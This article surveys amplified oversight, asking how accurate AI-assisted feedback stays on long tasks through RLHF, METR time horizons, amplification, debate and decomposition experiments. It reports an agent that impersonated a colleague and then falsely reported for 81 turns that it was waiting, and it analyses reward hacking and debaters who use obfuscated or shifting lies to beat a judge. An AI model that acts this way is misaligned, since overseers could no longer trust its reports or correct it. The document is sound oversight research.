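# Amplified oversight and long tasks: how far AI-assisted feedback stays accurate

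## What it means for feedback to stay accurate on longer tasks

Amplified oversight is a set of methods in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Researchers such as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also call it scalable oversight. Developers rely largely on people's judgements of AI work to train and check their models, but these judgements become less reliable as the work gets longer.

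In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty of giving accurate feedback on long tasks with an imagined AI system that writes contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that such a contract does what the client wanted. At three minutes a page, judging a single 3,000-page contract would take 150 hours, or close to four working weeks. Shah and colleagues propose training a second AI system to find flaws. It points the lawyer to a few lines, and the lawyer decides whether they defeat the client's purpose.

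The second system helps more when the lawyer is rejecting a contract than when the lawyer is approving one. Once the lawyer confirms a serious flaw, they know the contract is bad. If the system points to nothing, the lawyer can approve the contract only by assuming that the system would have found any flaw. Some flaws also can't be explained in a few lines. A definition on page 40 can make a warranty on page 2,100 worthless, and the lawyer then has to understand everything that connects them. Other methods split the work into parts or have two AI systems argue before a judge, and it is also uncertain how much these methods help as the work grows.

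The ideal, according to Shah and colleagues, is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the AI system had for producing the work and could reflect on the decision without limit. Nobody can observe this ideal, so an experiment has to use a stand-in for it, and the meaning of its accuracy figures depends on which stand-in it uses.

### How judgements train a model

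After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually turn it into a useful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several responses to the same request, and human raters mark which they prefer. Training needs more ratings than people can quickly provide, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a score r. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so a wider gap in scores means a more confident prediction. The main model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

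If a program can check the result, as when code has to pass a set of tests, the outcome can serve as the reward and no rater is needed. For other work, developers can replace the human rater with an AI system, for instance one that criticises and revises responses according to a written list of rules. Bridgers and colleagues describe two ways for people and AI systems to share the work. One gives the human rater an AI assistant that points out flaws or does part of the rating. The other has people and AI systems rate separately and combines their ratings according to who is likely to be more reliable on each item.

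A rater's mistakes affect every later step in this chain. Shah and colleagues report that reward models tend to favour longer responses over better ones. They suggest this is partly because raters who are tired, or who find the content hard to evaluate, may fall back on the rule that longer is better, which training then exploits. If they are right, the damage should be worst on long work, because it tires raters most and gives them the most to skip.

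### Task length, judging time and foresight

"Long" can mean several things here. *Task length* is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. *Judging time* is the time the overseer spends reaching a verdict. *Foresight* is how far ahead the overseer must predict consequences to judge an action now.

A task's length, the time needed to judge the result, and the foresight that judging requires can easily differ. Shah and colleagues mention a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that outplayed the best human players. A strong player chooses a move in minutes, so the task is short. But the move's worth may depend on the position a hundred moves later, so judging it requires looking far ahead, and rereading the board doesn't change that. By contrast, a piece of software might take an engineer eight hours to write and a test suite one minute to check. That task is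 long, but judging the result takes almost no time or foresight.

The amount of work is also easily confused with the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Marking all of them takes a thousand times as long as marking one, but no single problem becomes harder to mark. The length of a log is also an unreliable guide, because an AI agent, meaning a system that acts over many steps with tools, can fail and retry until a task of twenty operations takes eighty.

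Feedback accuracy is the share of an overseer's verdicts that agree with a reference verdict, the best available judgment of whether the work was good. The reference verdict might come from hidden tests or from a panel of experts given weeks to review the work. Here, the *accurate range* at level a is the longest task length L for which A(t), the feedback accuracy on tasks of length t, is at least a for every t up to L.

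Suppose lawyers who get one hour per verdict agree with the reference on 96% of contracts that took a day to draft, 91% of those that took a week and 70% of those that took three months. Their accurate range at the 90% level is at least a week and less than three months. It would probably be longer if they had a day per verdict, so an accurate range means little without the judging time. The 90% level can also mislead, because if nine in ten contracts are sound, a lawyer who approves all of them without reading them scores 90%.

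### Why length makes judging harder

Longer tasks involve more decisions, which give the overseer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an overseer judges each decision correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single misjudged decision makes the overall verdict wrong. The verdict would be right about 90% of the time for a task with ten decisions, and about 37% of the time for one with a hundred. Accuracy falls more slowly in real work, because many mistakes do not matter and an overseer can often check a result without checking every step.

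Real work is worse in another way, because an early action changes how the later ones look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those 81 turns would find little to object to, because the agent had renamed the account and misdirected the message before they began.

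Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom covered 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contradicted the error before the run failed, so a reader who knew where to look might have caught it. Human labellers had earlier marked a decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of those 88, Wang and colleagues placed the origin at an earlier step. This does not prove the labellers wrong, because a "decisive mistake" is defined differently from the earliest fault.

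The study provides limited evidence about feedback on long tasks. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation, with one instance reading each run. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions in a few dozen steps or fewer, far short of a week of work. Wang and colleagues also left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because they reasoned that no person or model reads that much in one pass. That is sensible for their purpose, but it removed the logs that would have been most useful for studying the effect of length.

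Long tasks also lead to situations that nobody has judged before. METR describes a typical task of many hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. An overseer who joins at hour nine has to reconstruct that knowledge from the log. A reward model trained on judgments of shorter work has a similar problem, because its score for the new situation is an extrapolation.

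Some results also arrive after the overseer has to give feedback. A contract clause is really tested when the parties have a dispute, perhaps years after they signed. Training needs feedback sooner than that, so the overseer has to predict the outcome. If the overseer is a lawyer, an AI assistant that finds the right page saves them time, but this does not by itself show how a court will read the clause.

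### How long the tasks have become

METR expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. It measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them and taking an average of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which this curve crosses one half. For task length t, the curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human time, not in how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

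*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 180 in 35 months, with an average doubling time of a little under five months.

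Estimates at the top of this scale are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has few very long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) could not rule out that one correction would cut leading models' horizons by as much as 60%. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

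Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

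The models do less well on everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's own agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve the models.

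These numbers don't measure what an overseer can judge. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, so judging takes little time even when the task is long. (METR still has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would reject.) Contracts don't come with a scoring program. A model could have a 12-hour horizon on some kind of work while its overseers have an accurate range of only two hours. The overseers then couldn't reliably tell its good ten-hour results from its bad ones.

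Both measures are in hours of skilled human work, so they can be compared, but they also share that unit's faults. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is tenfold. It is not yet known whether the difficulty of judging has a similar flat stretch, so a tenfold gain in accurate range could be a large achievement or a modest one. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but barely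 change the doubling time.

### More human time as the baseline

Any scheme of amplified oversight competes with the simpler option of paying people to spend longer judging. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treated this option as still workable. Developers could pay a lot of people to answer questions such as whether an agent had harmed anyone during a long run of actions, because such questions were not too hard yet, but he expected that to change.

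How long tasks can get before feedback stops being accurate depends on how much is spent on judging them. A rough estimate from a 2024 discussion on an AI alignment forum assumes that a model already given plenty of feedback on short tasks needs only about 1,000 judged samples of long tasks to apply what it learned to them. A $2,000,000 budget then allows $2,000 per sample, which buys ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time at $200 an hour. That might be enough for good feedback with no special oversight scheme. In a more expensive version, 100 skilled employees each spend five days per sample and finish all 1,000 in 50 days.

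Ten hours is ample time to review a 12-hour task, but it allows only 12 seconds a page for the 3,000-page contract.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 1,000 samples, which was a plausible guess. No experiment has settled how many long samples a model needs, and 100,000 samples judged with the same care would cost $200 million. If judging time has to rise in step with task length, and task length keeps doubling in a little under five months, the $2,000,000 also grows to roughly $12 million after a year, which a large developer could pay. Paying for more human time is therefore a stronger alternative to AI assistance than the contract example suggests. But the experts' skill may become the limit before money does. Extra hours help only if they lead the expert to a better verdict, and they may not, since a Go player does not come to understand a much stronger player's move just by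 looking at it for longer.

A fair comparison therefore gives the assisted and unassisted overseers the same total budget, including computing, and compares their accuracy at each task length. The assisted overseer also has to be more accurate than an AI rater working alone. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to the assistant, in which case the person adds cost without improving accuracy. Developers also can't assume that an AI rater alone is good enough. METR's November tests included scoring philosophical arguments, a task that can't be checked automatically, and Newsroom America reports that models did this less well than people.

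## What proofs say about judging long tasks

A person with a fixed amount of time can judge a longer task only if something else does most of the checking. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are three ways to arrange this. Researchers have proved theorems, mostly about debate, on how much a human judge has to check as the task grows. These theorems hold only under conditions that many long tasks don't meet.

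### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to AI assistants and combining the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It begins with a model M that can answer only short questions. A person receives a longer question, writes subquestions, gets M's answers and combines them. This team of person and model, often written Amp(M), can answer questions that neither could answer alone. Developers then train a new model to give the team's answers directly, without the subquestions. The new model replaces M, and the process repeats with still longer questions.

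Suppose M can judge half an hour of programming work, and the person always splits a task into four. The new model can judge two hours of work after one round, eight hours after two, and 32 hours after three. Nobody reads the 32 hours of work from start to finish. In each round the person writes four questions and combines four answers, so judging time stays about the same while task length quadruples.

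Errors can enter at every stage. The person may forget to ask something, such as whether two parts of the program store dates in the same format. M may answer a subquestion wrongly, or the person may combine correct answers badly. The new model may copy the team imperfectly, and this error spreads because the new model supplies the answers in the next round.

If M is right 95% of the time, and a combined answer is right only when all four answers under it are right, accuracy falls to 81% on two-hour tasks and 44% on eight-hour tasks. If M is right 99% of the time, the figures are 96% and 85%. Mistakes in splitting, combining or copying would lower these figures, while a person who notices that two answers contradict each other can do better. Christiano and colleagues reported results only for algorithmic problems, so how well people can split up ordinary work has to be tested separately.

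Recursive reward modelling uses earlier AI systems to help people evaluate work, whereas amplification uses them to help answer questions. It extends ordinary training with a reward model, the research direction set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). In the recursive version, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, people train the first agent using only their own feedback. That agent helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. A lawyer might train one agent to trace defined terms through a contract, then use it when judging another that drafts whole sections. If the first agent overlooks terms defined in an annex, the lawyer's feedback will probably overlook them too. The second agent can then learn to overlook annexes and, if so, will also overlook them when helping to judge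 the third.

### How a debate covers a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the system that said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

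"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is an enormous tree of arguments, replies and replies to those replies, but the judge hears only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will choose the reply that most damages the other's case, so the result of this one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can guess who is stronger without being able to judge the moves.

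Irving and colleagues studied which problems this idea lets a judge decide by replacing the human judge with an algorithm. A judge working alone can handle only problems that are quick to solve. With one AI system proposing answers, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question (as its square or cube, for instance), the judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponentially long time.

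Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. At least one of those counts must be false, so Bob points to a false one and Alice splits that half again. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left. The judge checks only Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. The same method works for a simulation of a million steps. Alice states the situation at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and after about 20 rounds the judge has one step left to check.

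The number of rounds in a debate can grow far more slowly than the work under dispute, which is the main theoretical reason to hope that debate can keep feedback accurate on longer tasks. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. It does not show that training will produce such play, or that a tired lawyer would judge as the procedure does. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies.

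In theory, amplification can solve the same problems as debate, because splitting questions to a polynomial depth also covers PSPACE. But debate can be shallower. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best one in two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he names a better one. An amplification tree that compares 1,000 destinations in pairs needs ten levels. Debate needs fewer steps here because Bob does the searching that the person would otherwise have to organise through subquestions.

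### An eight-hour task in 16 parts

An eight-hour programming task might divide into 16 half-hour parts, where a fault in any part ruins the result. A judge who examines every part and is right about each 95% of the time gets all 16 right about 44% of the time. With 99% accuracy on each part, this rises to 85%.

In a debate, Bob claims that there is a fault, and the two sides argue about where it could be. The judge rules on which half of the work the dispute belongs to, then which quarter, which eighth and which part. This takes four rulings instead of 16. If each ruling has a 95% chance of being right, all four are right about 81% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all four are right about 96% of the time. If the judge also has to rule on whether the last part is faulty, there are five rulings, and the 81% drops to 77%. The prime-counting game is better still, because Bob chooses the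 half himself and the judge only has to check sums and one number.

The difference grows with the length of the task. If each ruling is 95% accurate and the judge examines everything, each extra half hour of work multiplies overall accuracy by 0.95. When the judge follows one path, accuracy falls by that factor only each time the work doubles. Overall accuracy stays at or above 90% for tasks of up to one hour in the first case and two hours in the second. With 99% accurate rulings, those limits rise to five hours and 512 hours. Raising the accuracy of a single ruling from 95% to 99% therefore helps debate far more than it helps examining everything, and a debate whose judge is often wrong on single points gains little on a long task.

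These figures assume that the rulings fail independently, but judges who share a training and a culture make many of the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove those. If the rulings did fail independently, a majority vote of three judges who are each right 95% of the time would be right 99.3% of the time. The accurate range of the path would then jump to 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work, which isn't credible. Shared mistakes can even make the average look better, because a judge who completely misunderstands 5% of tasks and fully understands the rest gets all 16 parts right 95% of the time. But a debater who learns which tasks the judge misunderstands can win all of them.

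The example also requires that the honest debater can find the fault and that the fault lies in a single part. The contract in which a definition on page 40 makes a warranty on page 2,100 meaningless fails the second condition, because each page is fine when read alone. The condition would hold only if one of the parts were the claim that the two pages fit together.

### Lies that change with the path

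Since the judge sees only one path, a liar can tell a different story on each. Suppose Bob challenges part 3 of the program, and Alice defends it by saying an earlier function returns a sorted list. If he had challenged part 11 instead, she would have said the list is unsorted, because part 11 works only if it is. Each defence holds up by itself, and the judge would notice the contradiction only after hearing both.

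Irving and colleagues measured the effect of this freedom in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of the games if the liar could let the judge settle on any wrong digit. The honest player won 88.9% if the liar had to name one wrong digit at the start, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the honest player won 59.7% of the games without the commitment and 85.2% with it. Both players searched extensively through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the results apply to strong play with a fixed and rather simple judge.

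Cross-examination is a more general way to keep a dishonest debater from changing its story. Bob questions a separate copy of Alice that has not seen the rest of the debate. In an example from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. This copy doesn't know whether Bob will attack part 3 or part 11, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that this is easy to do with language models, because a developer can remove the earlier messages from the model's input.

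Cross-examination also lets the judge leave most of the debate unread. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge has to inspect. They describe a computation as a circuit of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the disputed gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates. They also proved that under any protocol the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

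The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. It also measures the judge's work only by how much the judge reads, but a lawyer can read a disputed sentence in seconds and need a day to understand it.

### When neither side can find the flaw

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false step that neither debater can locate. Alice can make one without knowing where the false step is, by splitting an easy question into parts so hard that Bob can't tell which one is wrong.

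*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard example, which again uses prime numbers. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing the smaller numbers into 16 ranges and saying that none contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of her 16 claims is false, but under the rules he must pick one. If only one is false, a random pick finds it one time in 16. Alice then splits that range into 16 smaller ranges, and the chance that Bob picks the false claim both times is one in 256.

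The judge then sees a critic attack part after part without finding anything wrong, exactly as would happen if the argument were correct. This is a serious problem for long tasks, because longer work has more places for a fault and more ways to divide the work so that the fault is hard to find. The 81% from the 16-part example also no longer holds, because good rulings by the judge don't help if Bob can't say which half to look at. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation appeared by itself in earlier experiments with debate, so a debater doesn't have to be unusually cunning to produce it.

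### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate (2024), in which Alice carries out the whole task and records every step in enough detail for a person to check it. Bob reads the record and names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and, where the step calls for human judgement, asks a person. "Doubly-efficient" means the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computing.

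If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is not much longer than doing the task takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, and the guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. A rater would therefore see the same number of sentences whether the contract ran to 30 pages or 3,000. The two pages that cancel each other out would no longer be a problem, provided that the record includes a step stating what the warranty covers under the definition. Bob would point to that step, and the rater would see both passages side by side.

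The full record also stops Alice's trick with the primes. She can't say in one line that a huge range contains no factors, because she has to write out the check for each number in it, and there are far too many to finish. But many honest arguments become impractical for the same reason. For example, a programmer would have to document in advance why every line of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

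People also disagree, so the theorem needs a second version in which each human answer is partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob challenges this, actual raters are asked, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

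The number of human judgements now depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's answers. A task has sensitivity K if shifting the probability of every human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. K is small when the result is an average over many answers, and very large when the result is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, since any single answer can reverse it. The number of judgements grows as K², and the saving disappears once K reaches about the square root of T.

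Even where K stays fixed as the task grows, "a constant number of human judgements" can be a large number. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million ratings for one disputed step, after which the honest side wins with a probability of at least 60%. Mathematicians rarely try to make such constants small, so this figure is not an estimate of how many ratings a real system would need.

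### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is meant to stop obfuscation without a full written record. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer, and that person's judgement determines the score.

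In the earlier example of 16 ranges with one hidden factor, Bob gives each range a 1 in 16 chance of being the false one. Whichever range Alice picks, it is probably free of factors, and Bob is off by only 1/16. If she splits it into 16 again and still can't locate the factor, he is off by about 1/256. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing, whereas in the older protocol she won when nobody could find the flaw. Under the theorem, Bob can always produce good enough probabilities using a bounded multiple of Alice's computing power.

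The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments by giving low probabilities to many subclaims at once. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer flips with a probability of at most ε, its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, however the flips are correlated. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority means flipping a quarter of the favourable studies, so the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4 however many studies there are. If a true claim can't be split up in a stable way, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safe way to fail. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

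Many long tasks are not stable in this sense. If a contract is sound only when all of its parts are sound, a claim split into q parts has ρ = q, the worst case. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With two-way splits, that is 1/32 for 16 parts and 1/2,048 for 1,024 parts. For the guarantee to be useful, Bob's computing has to grow roughly as the inverse square of this reward, so a task 64 times as long needs about 4,000 times as much computing. Wider splits don't help, because the computing Bob needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for a two-way split and about 280 trillion for a 16-way split. The protocol saves work mainly when the conclusion rests on a lot of evidence and no single piece is decisive.

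A result that uses only one AI system has much the same limit. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They prove that a single untrusted system can convince a judge if the task is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers changed. The judge can then check a sample, and in their most efficient protocol the number of human judgements grows as 1/ε, however long the task is. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every task. If one bad answer out of 1,000 can reverse the result, ε is below 1/1,000 and the judge has to check nearly everything. The drug review would be robust enough for this method, but the contract with one fatal clause would not.

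### Feedback on parts of a long output

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton start from the overseer's limit rather than from two arguing systems. They assume that people give reliable feedback on outputs up to a certain size and none on anything longer. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the system sets intermediate goals and another works out how to reach them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested this method as a route to amplified oversight.

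In their example, a high-level policy chooses and orders an essay's arguments, and low-level policies write each one out. If there are 16 arguments of 16 sentences each, the essay has 256 sentences, but nobody has to judge more than 16 items at a time. With two levels, an overseer who can judge at most L items at a time can therefore oversee an output of up to L² items.

When people can score each piece, feedback on the short pieces is enough. Yan and Lipton measure the system's regret, the total score it loses relative to the best two-level policy of the same kind. They prove that the regret of the whole is at most a sum of the regrets of the parts, plus a term of similar size. With a standard learning algorithm, the average regret per attempt shrinks as one over the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. For this to work, a low-level policy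 must also earn a large bonus for reaching its assigned goal. Otherwise, it might write an elegant passage that gives the next argument nothing to build on.

When people can only say which of two pieces is better, feedback on short pieces may not be enough. Comparing two versions of the opening argument doesn't show whether the opening matters more than the conclusion, so someone may also have to compare outlines. Yan and Lipton consider two ways of doing this. The overseer can judge an outline by how well the system currently writes up its points, which requires tracking the system's abilities as they change. Or the overseer can imagine that every point is written perfectly, which is easier but introduces a bias. With the easier method, halving the part of the error that comes from low-level feedback takes 16 times as many low-level comparisons, compared with four times as many for the first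 method.

Losses add up in Yan and Lipton's result, while accuracies multiply in the 16-part example, so the two calculations describe different kinds of work. An essay with one weak argument out of 16 is still mostly good, because its score is the sum of its parts' scores. A program may be useless if even one of its 16 parts has a fatal fault. Yan and Lipton's result is encouraging for work like the essay, but it assumes that someone has supplied good intermediate goals and that each one is reachable. They acknowledge that the learned policy is only as good as those goals. For a task that takes a person a month, the choice of goals may be the hardest thing to judge.

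### What the proofs leave out

Even a theorem that fitted a real task perfectly would support only part of the case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to establish: that the system has become good at debating, that being good at debating makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly concern the second, and they treat human judgement as correct by definition. In the caffeine example, if three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by predicting exactly that. Because the protocol checks what people would say, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how many make the mistake but doesn't correct it.

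Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes, Bob may have no single line of argument that changes the judge's mind. Tasks that are robust in Chen and colleagues' sense would tolerate a few such errors, but not a false belief that affects a large share of the answers. Training makes the problem worse, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn to exploit whatever the judge reliably gets wrong. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who err on some set of questions as an open problem.

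The proofs also require reasons that somebody can write down and divide into parts. This restricts mathematics less than it seems to. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows until the judge has to check one small inference. The judge may be able to check it from the form of the sentences, without knowing what the terms mean. But an experienced lawyer may feel that a clause will cause trouble without being able to say why, and may be right. Doubly-efficient debate can't record such a feeling as a step, and prover-estimator debate can't split it into subclaims, so a judge who accepts only stated reasons will sometimes reject the better answer.

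Facts about the future are a different kind of gap, because no debater knows them. Debate can still handle some tasks that require foresight. For example, a judge who can't evaluate a Go move can have the two sides play out the game and count the score, because the rules determine what follows from each move. Irving and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is very unlikely. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both debaters supply the random numbers, and it lets Bob challenge any probability that Alice states. The judge then tests that probability by drawing more samples, such as by asking more raters when it concerns what raters think. The judge can't test a probability about how a court will read a contract clause in 2031 this way, because there is nothing to sample yet.

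## Experiments that divide a long task into short ones

Amplification and debate both depend on combining judgements that each take minutes into a sound judgement of work that takes hours. The proofs start with a task already divided into checkable steps, so they can't show how well real work divides. Researchers have tried dividing tasks involving puzzles, film reviews, novels and the work of AI agents. Most of these experiments measured the quality of the finished work. The film-review experiment measured how often the combined judgement was right, but each text was only about a page long.

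### Problems that divide cleanly

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification in 2018 on simple algorithmic tasks. A similar puzzle shows why such tasks are easy to divide. Suppose 64 people change seats whenever a bell rings, and a table lists where the person in each seat moves. Where is the person who started in seat 5 after 32 rings? One assistant can find that person's seat after 16 rings, and another can start from that seat and work out the next 16. After five rounds of splitting, each question only requires looking up one row of the table.

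Each assistant needs only the table and a seat number, and returns one number. The way to combine the answers is clear, and a program can split the task and check the result.

Office and research work rarely has these properties. An analyst writing a market report may discover in the third hour that two sources count customers differently, which changes what needed checking in the first hour. No list of subquestions written at the start would have included that check. Success on algorithmic tasks therefore shows that a model can learn from divided questions, but it doesn't show how much is lost when a person has to decide where to divide them.

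### Ten minutes per programmer

In relay programming, each member of a team works on a hard programming problem for at most ten minutes before passing it on. One suggested problem is to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. The person who suggested it expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours.

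With ten-minute turns, a team would reach five hours of work after 30 turns if nobody needed time to catch up, and after 50 turns if every player spent four minutes of each turn reading notes.

A player in the trials compared joining a half-solved problem to returning to one's own project after a break. When the notes left out what people had tried and, above all, what to do next, the newcomer had to spend time reconstructing it, and the time limit added pressure. An observer thought the trials were very informative about how to design software for divided work, but supported few conclusions about whether dividing work succeeds in general, partly because the make-up of the teams and the software they used complicated the results.

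The trials also tested problem-solving rather than oversight. A program can check the answer to such a puzzle immediately, so nobody had to judge the quality of a colleague's work.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step of it. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that counted against each step.

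Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. No judge saw the other steps. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The method gave the correct verdict on 69% of 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With simpler arguments, in which quotes supported the main claim directly, accuracy was 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the longer arguments were better.

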